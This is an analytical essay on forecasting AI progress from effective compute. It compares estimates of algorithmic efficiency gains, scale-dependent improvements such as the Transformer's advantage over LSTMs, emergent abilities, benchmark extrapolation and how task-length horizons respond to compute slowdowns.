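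Their forecasts were nevertheless close to each other. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 after about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Scher predicted that a year later a model could score 65 with a twentieth of that compute, and the critic predicted about a thirteenth. Scher's overall estimate of algorithmic progress is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

### Inferring efficiency from prices

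Prices are another source of evidence, because they are public even when training compute is secret. Aschenbrenner used the launch prices of GPT-3 and GPT-4 for his rough check. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to much better data in *The Price of Progress*. For models available between April 2024 and November 2025, they multiplied the number of tokens each model needed for a benchmark by the lowest price per token on the market. They then estimated how quickly the cost of reaching a given score fell.

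Counting tokens matters because newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they can cost more per question even when their price per token is low. The cost of running a benchmark at a fixed score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 per year. Scher looked only at the price per token and found that it fell by a factor of about 82 per year.

Part of the fall in price comes from competition and cheaper chips. Gundlach and colleagues looked at models that anyone can download and run to remove the effect of competition. Many companies offer these models, so their prices should stay close to the cost of running them. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a fall of about 3 times a year that they attribute to better algorithms.

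The rate depended strongly on the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models and 1.7-fold for the lowest. These figures still include the effects of competition and cheaper chips, but the difference is a reason not to use a single rate for all levels of ability.

The result of 3 times a year matches the estimate from historical language models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares both with a guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The three figures correspond to halving times of 6 to 8 months. But the match is weak confirmation, because the historical estimate concerns the compute needed to train a model, while prices reflect the compute needed to run one. For example, a developer can train a small model on much more text than the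 scaling laws recommend, which reduces the compute needed for each answer but can increase the compute needed for training. The same problem weakened Aschenbrenner's price check.

Developers can also move compute in the opposite direction, from training to use. To check his trend, Scher compares two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one performed better with a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed for a given level of performance would fall about 40-fold a year. But the newer model cost more to use because it wrote far more tokens in its answers, so some of the apparent gain in training efficiency came from moving compute from training to use.

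### Catching up and moving the frontier

The estimates of 16 and 60 times a year measure catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to reproduce a known ability falls. No model can yet automate research, so forecasting that ability depends instead on how much algorithmic progress raises the best performance achievable with a given amount of compute. MIRI makes this distinction and claims to measure only catch-up.

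Catching up is easier because followers know that the goal is possible and often know roughly how the leader reached it. They can also use the leader's model to train their own (distillation). Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the ability of an earlier model, BERT, with about 3% of its training compute. This apparent 33-fold gain in efficiency leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Distillation needed BERT to exist first, so it couldn't have produced a model 33 times further along the effective-compute axis.

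The fit to LLaMA models comes closer to measuring progress at the frontier, because it follows the most capable models and excludes those known to be distilled. Scher objects that public information often doesn't show which models are distilled, and that future developers will use existing models to train new ones. These are fair reasons to include distilled models when measuring catch-up, but not when forecasting the first automated AI researcher, because there will be no such model to copy. Including distilled models changed the central estimate only from a factor of 6 a year to a factor of 5.

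Frontier progress may not always be slow. Scher notes that if returns to extra compute diminish quickly at the frontier, an algorithm that achieves the same improvement as that compute would be worth a very large multiple. Neither method measures this directly, because doing so would require training a very large model with old algorithms.

### Better data and further training

Most of these estimates count every improvement other than compute as algorithmic progress. The 2024 paper can't distinguish between methods that learn more from the same text and the use of better text. Epoch AI observes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At a rate of 10 times a year, the newer model would be about a million times as efficient, but the two models' designs don't seem different enough to explain that. Better data could explain much of it, because developers now filter their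 text carefully, generate some of it with other models and pay billions of dollars for material that teaches particular skills.

The source of the gain matters for the forecast. A better network design probably helps with most tasks, while data that teaches mathematics may mostly help with mathematics. If developers buy data for the skills that benchmarks test, measured efficiency will grow faster than efficiency at research. Epoch AI thinks this is a reason to lower the estimates, but only slightly, because models apply some of what they learn to other tasks.

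Training after the main run causes a similar problem. The 2024 paper excludes it, which is one reason its estimate is lower. Scher includes the improvements from this training but generally leaves out its compute. This probably makes little difference for most of the models, because Scher believes they used less than a tenth as much compute after the main run as during it. For a model such as Grok 4, which used a lot, the omission makes training look more efficient than it was.

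### What the rates add up to over four years

Over four years, the estimates add up to very different totals.

| Yearly gain | Estimate | OOMs a year | Gain over four years | OOMs over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, 2024, rounded | 0.48 | 81× | 1.9 |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, 2025, central estimate | 0.78 | about 1,300× | 3.1 |
| 16× | MIRI, median for catch-up | 1.20 | about 66,000× | 4.8 |
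| 60× | MIRI, weighted average for catch-up | 1.78 | about 13 million× | 7.1 |

The highest and lowest results differ by 5.2 OOMs, more than the total increase Aschenbrenner expected from compute and algorithms together between GPT-4 and the end of 2027. A forecaster who applied the catch-up rate of 60 to the frontier could reach Aschenbrenner's total from algorithms alone in under three years.

The lower half of the table is hard to justify for frontier forecasts, but the upper half is also uncertain. Epoch AI's later review gives a best guess of a 10-fold gain per year, including training after the main run, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Over four years that would be 4 OOMs, with a range of 1.2 to 6.8. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) also reports that published rates differ by an order of magnitude. In *The software intelligence explosion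 debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that better evidence will have to come from experiments. Experimenters can choose the algorithm and the amount of compute separately, which would remove the selection bias Whitfill described.

How much the rate of algorithmic progress affects the forecast date depends on how the forecaster chose the distance to automated research. Suppose physical compute grows by half an OOM a year and automated research is a fixed 5 OOMs of effective compute away. It then arrives in 5.1 years if algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by 3 each year, and in 2.2 years if it multiplies it by 60.

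Aschenbrenner instead sets the distance equal to the increase in effective compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so the distance also depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. Physical compute supplied about 3.75 OOMs of that increase. Four years of algorithmic progress would bring the total to 5.7 OOMs at 3 times a year, or 10.9 at 60 times a year. An equally large next jump would take 5.8 years at the lower rate and 4.8 at the higher one. Most of the effect cancels out because faster progress also makes the earlier jump larger, but this works only if the rate was the same in both periods. A forecaster who measures the past jump at 3 times a year and then assumes 60 times for the future gets an early date just by changing the rate between the two periods.

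## Is an algorithmic improvement worth the same multiple at every scale?

We can add log A to log C only if A is the same for small and large training runs. A method that gives a tenfold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP adds one OOM of effective compute at 10²⁵ FLOP only if it gives a tenfold gain there too.

Epoch AI illustrates the problem by drawing two lines on a graph of capability against compute, one for the old method and one for the new. If the lines are parallel, a single value of A describes the improvement. If the new line is steeper, the horizontal distance between the lines grows with compute, so the improvement is scale-dependent, meaning that its value depends on how much compute the developer uses.

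### How fast the gain grows

Take two methods whose losses approach the same floor F:

- old method: L = F + k × C^(−p)
- new method: L = F + m × C^(−q)

If q is larger than p, the new method's loss falls faster as compute grows. Let f be the compute-equivalent gain, so that the new method needs only C/f to match the old method at compute C. We can find f in four steps:

1. Set the reducible losses equal: m × (C/f)^(−q) = k × C^(−p).
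2. Rearrange: (C/f)^q = (m/k) × C^p.
3. Take the root: C/f = (m/k)^(1/q) × C^(p/q).
4. Solve for the gain: f = (k/m)^(1/q) × C^(1 − p/q).

The gain scales as C^(1 − p/q). It is constant when p equals q, and we can add log f to log C as a fixed number only in that case. When q is larger than p, the gain grows with compute. With p = 0.05 and q = 0.06, the exponent is 1/6, so each OOM of compute raises the gain by a factor of about 1.5 and six OOMs raise it tenfold. A twofold gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP would become a twentyfold gain at 10²⁵.

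In this formula, C is the old method's compute. If C is instead the new method's compute, which is usually the figure we know, the gain grows as C^(q/p − 1). In the same example, it rises by a factor of about 1.6 per OOM.

The gain can also become infinite, because if the old method has a higher floor, no amount of compute will let it match the new method below that floor. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found signs of one problem or the other in image recognition. The compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while that needed for 88% halved every 0.67 months. This pattern could come from newer methods with steeper curves or from older methods that had stopped improving with more compute, and a single value of A fits neither case.

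### Gains that do not multiply

Adding up separate improvements in OOMs also assumes that their gains multiply, so that a twofold gain and a threefold gain make a sixfold one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this while looking for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated from historical language models. They took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one modern part at a time with an older one. They measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3, and found that most of the modern parts saved little compute.

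| Modern part | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Newer activation function, a simple calculation inside each layer | 1.17× |
| Newer way of encoding the order of the tokens | 1.44× |
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's calculation instead of after it | 1.87× |
| Newer optimizer, the rule for adjusting the parameters | 1.67× |
| Newer schedule for the size of the adjustments | under 1.05× |

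They then put four older parts back at once. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a 3.55-fold difference, but the measured difference was 1.33-fold. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. For this comparison, the individual gains multiplied to 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9.

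Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a design depend on each other. An old component might work worse in a modern design than it did in its original one, so swapping it in would exaggerate how much the newer component improves on it. The size of the discrepancy depends on how they measure it. The 1.33 comes from curves fitted through many training runs, while individual runs give 2.7, which is much closer to the prediction. For the LSTM, individual runs give 5.9, so that discrepancy is better supported.

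*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) supports the same conclusion. It combined seven training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with seven public text collections from the same years. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest recipe gave an efficiency gain of 3.7 times and the newest text a gain of 12 times, which would multiply to 44. Measured together, they improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. Adding the two separate gains in OOMs would therefore give 1.6 instead of 1.2.

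### The Transformer's growing advantage

A gain of 7.9 is far below 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues took rough figures from other research for three improvements they did not test: a gain of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token; 3 for better text; and 1.6 for better tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Even if all these gains multiply, the total is only about 76, which is about 290 times smaller than 22,000.

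But a loss of 5.3 is an easy target that a Transformer can reach with about 10¹⁵ FLOP. To test whether the gain grows with scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters on the same web text. They tuned the learning rate (the size of the adjustments made in training) for each type of network and fitted a curve to the lowest loss at each level of compute. As the target loss became stricter, the modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9× to 29×.

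The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a Transformer with components from around 2017, and 0.093 for a modern Transformer. Switching from the LSTM to the Transformer made the line much steeper, and later changes hardly affected its slope. The gain from replacing the LSTM with the modern Transformer therefore grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in Transformer compute.

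This may partly explain why estimates of the Transformer's value differ so much. Ho and colleagues (2024) put it at 7.2, but warned that this would be too low if the Transformer mainly helped developers use more compute productively. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, put it at 20 to 50. The two Transformers in their comparison took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ and 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, and the older translation systems took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ and 1.2 × 10²¹. Among other differences between the comparisons, the estimate of 50 comes from comparing one Transformer with an ensemble of older models working together, which makes the older method appear to need more compute.

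Sanderson and colleagues also trained small models to test the difference between improvements that depend on compute and those that don't. The compute-independent improvements together gave a gain of up to 3.5×. Those they classed as compute-dependent made the smaller models worse and made little difference to the larger ones. These results fit their classification, but the models were too small to show a large gain from the compute-dependent improvements.

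Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that older evidence is mixed. A 2017 study found no difference in scaling exponent between LSTMs and another recurrent network, or between two optimizers, but a 2021 study of speech models found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs. Both results are compatible with the idea that most improvements shift the scaling curve and only a few change its slope.

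### Rebuilding the 22,000-fold gain

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute budget of 2023.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 2.5 |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7× | 0.6 |
| Improvements that don't depend on scale | 2.6× | 0.4 |
| Total | about 3,360× | 3.5 |

Kaplan and colleagues recommended using extra compute mostly for larger models, while the later Chinchilla study recommended increasing model size and data at similar rates. Gundlach and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to calculate the gain from switching to the second recommendation, without training any models. The two recommendations perform about equally well near 10²⁰ FLOP, but the calculated gain is 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and more than 40-fold at 10²⁵ FLOP.

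The Transformer and the better balance account for 88% of the total in OOMs. They also imply that an LSTM would need about 1,300 times as much compute as a 2017-style Transformer with well-balanced data. To match such a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, an LSTM would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is within the range of estimates for GPT-4's training compute. The largest LSTM in the experiments used only about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so this figure requires extrapolating the LSTM's curve by eight OOMs.

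A small error in the slope changes the total greatly over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of their paper gave 6,930, about twice the current figure.

The LSTM's slope could also be wrong because researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and much less time on LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tried a two-layer version, which did worse at every size, but they say more extensive tuning might have improved the LSTM's curve. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, an older Nvidia chip.

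The total of 3,360 leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. It excludes gains from better text and tokenizers, and including the earlier estimates of 3 and 1.6 for these would raise it to about 16,000 if the gains multiplied. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that the assumed gain of 2 for mixture-of-experts models is also too low. It cites two studies that estimate gains of 7 at 10²² FLOP and 20 at 10²⁰, and that both estimate the gain grows with scale.

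The near-match to 22,000 is weak evidence for the reconstruction. With so many uncertain factors, it isn't hard to get close to that number, which may itself be wrong because of the selection bias Whitfill described. The measured increase from 7.9 to 29 is better evidence for scale dependence because it doesn't rely on the long extrapolation.

Patel and Han trained models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 100 times the compute of the largest LSTM run. But their oldest recipe is GPT-2's, which already used a Transformer, so they couldn't check the LSTM result. They think their figure of 1.57 times a year is lower than the usual 3 times partly because some improvements help only at larger scales. Many changes to network design keep large training runs from breaking down. If an old method fails completely at 10²⁵ FLOP, no multiple of compute describes its disadvantage there.

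Other gains may shrink with scale. Patel and Han suspect that carefully filtering text helps small models most, because large ones have room to learn from lower-quality text too. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute, but using all the text was best with enough compute. Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A forecaster who measures A on small models could therefore get a value too low or too high for the largest ones.

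### The measured rate depends on the reference method

Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a company trained the same mixture-of-experts Transformer with more compute each year and never improved the algorithm, its algorithmic efficiency would grow by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM. It would not grow at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer, because they assume that mixture-of-experts models are twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers at every scale.

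The gain over the older method grows only because the slopes differ. If physical compute grows by g_C OOMs a year, the gain grows by (q/p − 1) × g_C OOMs a year. With p = 0.067, q = 0.093 and compute growing by half an OOM a year, the gain grows by about 0.19 OOMs, or 56%, a year. Some measured algorithmic progress may therefore come from compute growth making an old invention more valuable.

When A is constant, changing the reference date only shifts the effective-compute axis. When a new method has a steeper curve, changing the reference also stretches the axis. Each OOM of modern Transformer compute equals about 1.4 OOMs of LSTM compute (0.093/0.067). The forecast date stays the same only if the forecaster measures the distance and the rate against the same reference.

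Suppose automated research requires 5 OOMs more compute with today's Transformer, and nobody improves the algorithm. If compute grows by 0.5 OOMs a year, automated research arrives in 10 years. Measured in LSTM compute, the distance is 6.9 OOMs and the growth rate is 0.69 OOMs a year, which also gives 10 years. But a forecaster who divides the Transformer distance of 5 OOMs by the LSTM rate of 0.69 gets 7.2 years. This error is easy to make when the rate comes from a historical dataset that includes LSTMs and the distance comes from recent models.

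### If compute growth slows

Forecasters who extrapolate a straight line usually treat growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency as separate, so that if developers run short of money, chips or electricity, g_C falls and g_A stays the same. Scale-dependent improvements link the two growth rates, because part of their gain appears only when developers use more compute.

The 88% figure does not measure how strong this connection is, because the Transformer already had a large advantage over the LSTM in small models, which did not require further growth in compute. Forethought separates the two effects using figures from the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. From 2017 to 2025, algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold if compute grew as it did historically, but 155-fold if compute stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Holding compute fixed lengthens the doubling time from about 7 months to about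 13, so roughly half of the progress, measured in orders of magnitude, depended on growing compute. Even the slower rate comes mostly from one invention, the Transformer.

Suppose automated research is 5 OOMs of effective compute away. Physical compute adds 0.5 OOMs a year and algorithms add 0.48, half of which is proportional to compute growth.

| Growth of physical compute (OOMs a year) | Years if algorithmic progress is independent | Years if half of it depends on compute growth |
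|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 0.25 | 6.8 | 8.2 |
| 0 | 10.4 | 20.8 |

The two assumptions give the same date if compute keeps growing at its past rate, but dates ten years apart if it stops growing.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of an even stronger dependence on scale, in which capability is min(A, T) × T (T is training compute). If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A to 1,000 adds nothing more until T also grows. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues overstate the evidence when they say Gundlach and colleagues have shown "conclusively" that the ordinary product A × T is wrong. The experiments used models too small to support that, especially since the main result compares Transformers with a single older type of network.

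Cunningham and colleagues also explain why slower compute growth might do less damage than these calculations suggest. Developers may have found methods that work well at large scale because they expected to have more compute each year. They had little reason to look for methods that need more compute than they had, and no way to test them. If compute stopped growing, they could work harder on getting better results from small training runs, as some university researchers already do. They would then depend less on compute than they did in the past.

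Some evidence suggests that progress can continue without much growth in training compute. Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year although training compute had grown little, and it thought better data was the more likely explanation. Forethought says that training runs far larger than today's could allow new kinds of improvement, in which case algorithmic progress could be faster than in the past.

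## Why does capability look straight on this axis, and what does one order of magnitude buy?

In the forecasting equation, capability rises by a fixed amount b for every OOM of effective compute. Whether past models fit this pattern depends on the unit used to measure capability. Depending on the unit, b could be a number of percentage points, a multiple of task length or a step up the human ranking.

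### Straight in one unit, bent in another

Suppose a test's questions are each marked right or wrong, and every order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute adds 2 to a model's log-odds of answering correctly. The log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance of a right answer, so they are 0 when p is 50%.

| OOMs added | Log-odds | Score | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 12% | |
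| 1 | 0 | 50% | 38 points |
| 2 | 2 | 88% | 38 points |
| 3 | 4 | 98% | 10 points |

The scores form a straight line in log-odds but an S-shaped curve in percentages. The first three models' percentages also fall on a straight line, but extending that line would predict a score of 126% for the fourth. Going from 98% to 99.9% adds only two points but takes nearly 1.5 more OOMs, which matters for any job in which a model must almost never fail.

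Any curve that keeps rising becomes a straight line if we stretch the vertical axis in the right places. A straight line through past models is therefore weak evidence if the forecaster chose the unit after seeing the data. The evidence is much stronger if the forecaster fixes the unit and the line in advance and later models fall on that line.

In a footnote to *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner rejects the idea that only prediction error scales smoothly, and says that showing a smooth trend on benchmarks is usually a matter of "finding the right log-log graph". His example is OpenAI's plot of GPT-4's coding performance, in which the mean log pass rate (the average logarithm of the chance of solving each problem) followed a consistent trend over 6 orders of magnitude of compute. However, forecasters who search for the right graph after seeing the results will nearly always find one.

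The GPT-4 example is stronger because OpenAI used the trend to predict the performance of a model outside the fit. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), a power law fitted to smaller models accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. OpenAI used a similar method to predict the model's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

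In another footnote, Aschenbrenner claims a consistent trend over more than 15 OOMs of effective compute. That trend starts from the original scaling law for loss, and some of those OOMs come from estimates of algorithmic efficiency. Researchers often make such estimates by assuming that a scaling law holds, so the estimates don't independently confirm it.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

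Some abilities don't follow a straight line on this axis. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On a graph, performance stays near random guessing until compute passes some threshold and then rises well above chance, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that the choice of measure produces most of these jumps. Suppose an answer has five digits and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵, while the expected number of wrong digits is 5(1 − p).

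| Chance of getting each digit right | Whole answer right | Expected wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 98% | 90% | 0.1 |

In arithmetic, steady progress on individual digits looks like a sudden gain if we count only perfect answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models with multiplication and addition problems. When they counted wrong digits instead, the same outputs showed smooth improvement. When they kept the strict measure but added many more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of benchmarks, more than 92% of the abilities that others had labelled emergent appeared under just two measures, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer.

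Not every jump disappears this way. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice exams over the course of training. It scored them on whether they chose the right answer, on the probability they gave to the correct choice, and on a measure of squared error. All three measures began to improve only after the training loss fell below a certain point. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists modular arithmetic and some translation tasks among those where jumps remain.

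Schaeffer and colleagues show convincingly that many jumps in capability come from strict scoring, but this is of limited help to a forecaster, who has to find the smooth measure while the ability is still missing and know how it converts into success. Research often has strict criteria for success. If a project has 1,000 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it, a model that gets 99% of steps right almost never finishes. At 99.9% it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.99% about 90%. This change from useless to useful would barely be visible on a graph of accuracy per step.

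### Predicting models left out of the fit

Fitting a line to some models and testing it on others guards against choosing a unit after seeing the results. This works very well for loss. *Predict before you train* (2026), a study of models for particle physics, fitted a scaling law to training runs of up to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. It then predicted the loss of five later models with up to 113 times as much compute, and the largest error was 0.66%.

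Benchmark scores are harder to predict. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments at Apple and measured twelve benchmarks. They used the formula

−ln Q = k/C^α

where Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted for guessing, C is training compute, and k and α are constants for each benchmark. Taking logarithms again gives ln(−ln Q) = ln k − α ln C, which is a straight line and very nearly the log-log graph that Aschenbrenner had in mind. They fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted models with up to 6.7 times more. The average error was 2 percentage points. It was only 0.5 points on SciQ, a test of science questions, but 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

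Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance when they fitted the curves, because those results were too noisy. Their method therefore works only after an ability has begun to appear, so forecasters can't use it to predict when a model still scoring near chance will start to improve.

A good fit to past data is also weak evidence that a line will extrapolate well. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) fitted curves to the first 80,000 steps of training and predicted performance at 1.4 million. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, every curve explained more than 90% of the variation in the early data. But the prediction from loss missed by 9 points, while a prediction from a measure tailored to the task missed by 0.3.

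| Prediction | Distance beyond the fitted data | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, *Predict before you train* | up to 113× compute | 0.26% on average |
| Twelve benchmarks, Krajewski and colleagues | up to 6.7× compute | 2 points on average |
| HellaSwag from loss, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* | about 18× training steps | 9 points |
| HellaSwag from a task-specific measure, same study | about 18× training steps | 0.3 points |

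These distances are between 0.8 and 2.1 OOMs, and the GPT-4 coding prediction covered about 3. Aschenbrenner extends his line by 5.

Performance on many benchmarks is less regular. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed 46 tasks and found that performance followed a simple function of the loss on only 18, or 39%. On the rest it fell, rose and then fell, jumped, had no trend, or varied too much to show a clear curve. This count is strict, because it treats an S-shaped jump as a failure even though such a curve may be regular. It is more worrying that the pattern changed so easily. On a test of common-sense questions, one group's models got better and then worse as they grew, while another group's improved smoothly. The two set-ups differed in the number of answer choices, among other things.

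All these tests used physical compute or loss, and most held the training method fixed. The forecast depends on the line also holding for effective compute as methods and data change. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even when they differ in size, design or tokenizer. This supports counting better network design as additional effective compute, but developers have also changed their data a great deal, and Patel and Han attribute most of the recent progress to data.

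Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested whether the relationship between compute and scores lasts as methods change. For each of six benchmarks, they drew an S-shaped curve that 98% of models should fall below at each level of training compute, then checked it against models from the following months. On four benchmarks, between 96% and 100% of the later models fell below the curve. On hard maths problems, too many later models beat it. They compared models only at levels of compute that both periods covered, so they didn't test whether the curves extrapolate to larger models.

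Their result is hard to capture with a single efficiency multiple A. From mid-2024 to early 2025, better methods raised the best maths scores at a given level of compute but barely changed the best scores on the four stable benchmarks, so how much A grew depends on which benchmark is used to measure it. To forecast automated research, a forecaster would need to know whether research is more like maths or the other four benchmarks.

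### Task length

Time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, has become the most popular unit for these forecasts. A simple argument suggests that its logarithm should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute. Suppose a model fails at each step of a task with a small probability h, and any failure ruins the whole task. Its chance of finishing n steps is about e^(−hn), which equals 50% when n = 0.69/h, so halving the failure rate doubles the horizon. If the failure rate falls as a power of effective compute, as the reducible loss does, then the horizon rises as a power of effective compute, which gives the straight line. The argument is rough because real models can notice and correct some mistakes.

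Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured the slope with algorithms held fixed. They used two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because each includes several sizes trained in much the same way. They fitted one slope to 30 combinations of model and benchmark, covering about four orders of magnitude of training compute. The slope was about 0.454, so ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long (10^0.454). Doubling the horizon would take about 4.6 times the compute.

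The common slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups, but the points level off at the top. This could be because Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, which left the large ones short of data for their size. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss, and the figure rose to 95%. A curve that flattens as compute grows explained 97%.

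The 30 points are weaker evidence than their number implies because they come from only two model families, Qwen and Llama. Whitfill and colleagues inferred the Qwen horizons from benchmark scores instead of measuring them directly. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, but less carefully than METR usually does. They describe the results as broadly consistent with a straight line, but not decisive.

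*10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, a LessWrong post, plots METR's time horizons against Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and gets a steeper slope of 0.694, or about 5 times the horizon for ten times the compute. The fit does not hold algorithms fixed. The post points out that Qwen2 72B took roughly as much compute as GPT-3.5 but could handle much longer tasks.

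Using only GPT models lowers the slope to 0.509, or 3.2 times per OOM, but leaves just four data points. That slope is close to the one Whitfill and colleagues found, which makes sense if, as Aschenbrenner says, the early GPT models improved mainly by getting bigger.

| Data | Algorithms held fixed? | Longer horizon per tenfold compute | OOMs for a 100 times longer horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families | Yes, approximately | 2.8× | 4.4 |
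| Models from several developers | No | 4.9× | 2.9 |
| Four GPT models | No | 3.2× | 3.9 |

Only the slope in the top row, 0.454, belongs on an effective-compute axis. Suppose physical compute and algorithms each add half an OOM of effective compute a year. With a slope of 0.454, the full OOM makes horizons grow 2.8 times a year. A slope of 0.694 would give 4.9 times a year, but this counts algorithmic progress twice, because the steeper slope already includes it. The steeper slope should be applied only to the half OOM of physical compute, which gives 2.2 times a year.

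The fit in the LessWrong post is also loose. Compute explains 73% of the variation in horizons, and release date is a better predictor. Epoch AI had no compute estimates for several important models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3. A commenter who appears to be the post's author later dismissed the data as no longer relevant because horizons have grown faster since reasoning models arrived.

Whitfill and colleagues also use the growth in horizons to estimate algorithmic progress. Horizons had doubled about every seven months, or roughly 0.52 OOMs a year. Dividing by the slope of 0.454 gives about 1.1 OOMs of effective compute a year. Physical compute accounted for about 0.6 OOMs of this, leaving 0.55 OOMs for algorithms, a gain of about 3.5 times a year (95% interval: about 2 to 37 times).

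This is a reasonable way to estimate A, but it assumes that horizons rise in a straight line with effective compute. A is chosen to make the history fit that line, so the same history can't be evidence for the line. The estimate is close to the factor of 3 a year that Ho and colleagues got from different data. This gives it some independent support, though the interval is so wide that many other values would also agree with it.

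### What a compute slowdown would do to task length

The main purpose of the paper is to work out how much longer tasks would take to reach if compute grew more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute. If X is the compute spent on experiments, then

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × X^λ

where λ sets how much more experimental compute helps and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to X^λ/A^β. This rate is steady only when the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so in the long run g_A = (λ/β) × g_X.

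If companies keep dividing their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, both grow at the same rate g. The growth of log horizon is then

0.454 × (1 + λ/β) × g

Halving the growth of compute halves everything, including algorithmic progress. This link is stronger than the one in Forethought's figures, where about half of algorithmic progress depended on growing compute. Its cause is also different: researchers find fewer improvements when they can run fewer experiments.

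Whitfill and colleagues then apply OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability it arrives seven years later than on the old trend. Harder targets are delayed longer because more of the remaining progress has to happen after the slowdown. If the line also flattens, as the data weakly suggests, even a one-week horizon at 50% reliability is delayed by seven years instead of two.

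They call the scenario primarily illustrative, and it depends on some strong assumptions. The undelayed date of 2029 assumes that horizons double every seven months, but they have since grown faster than that. The theory also assumes that horizons and compute have grown at constant rates, so a period in which horizon growth sped up and compute growth didn't would be evidence against it.

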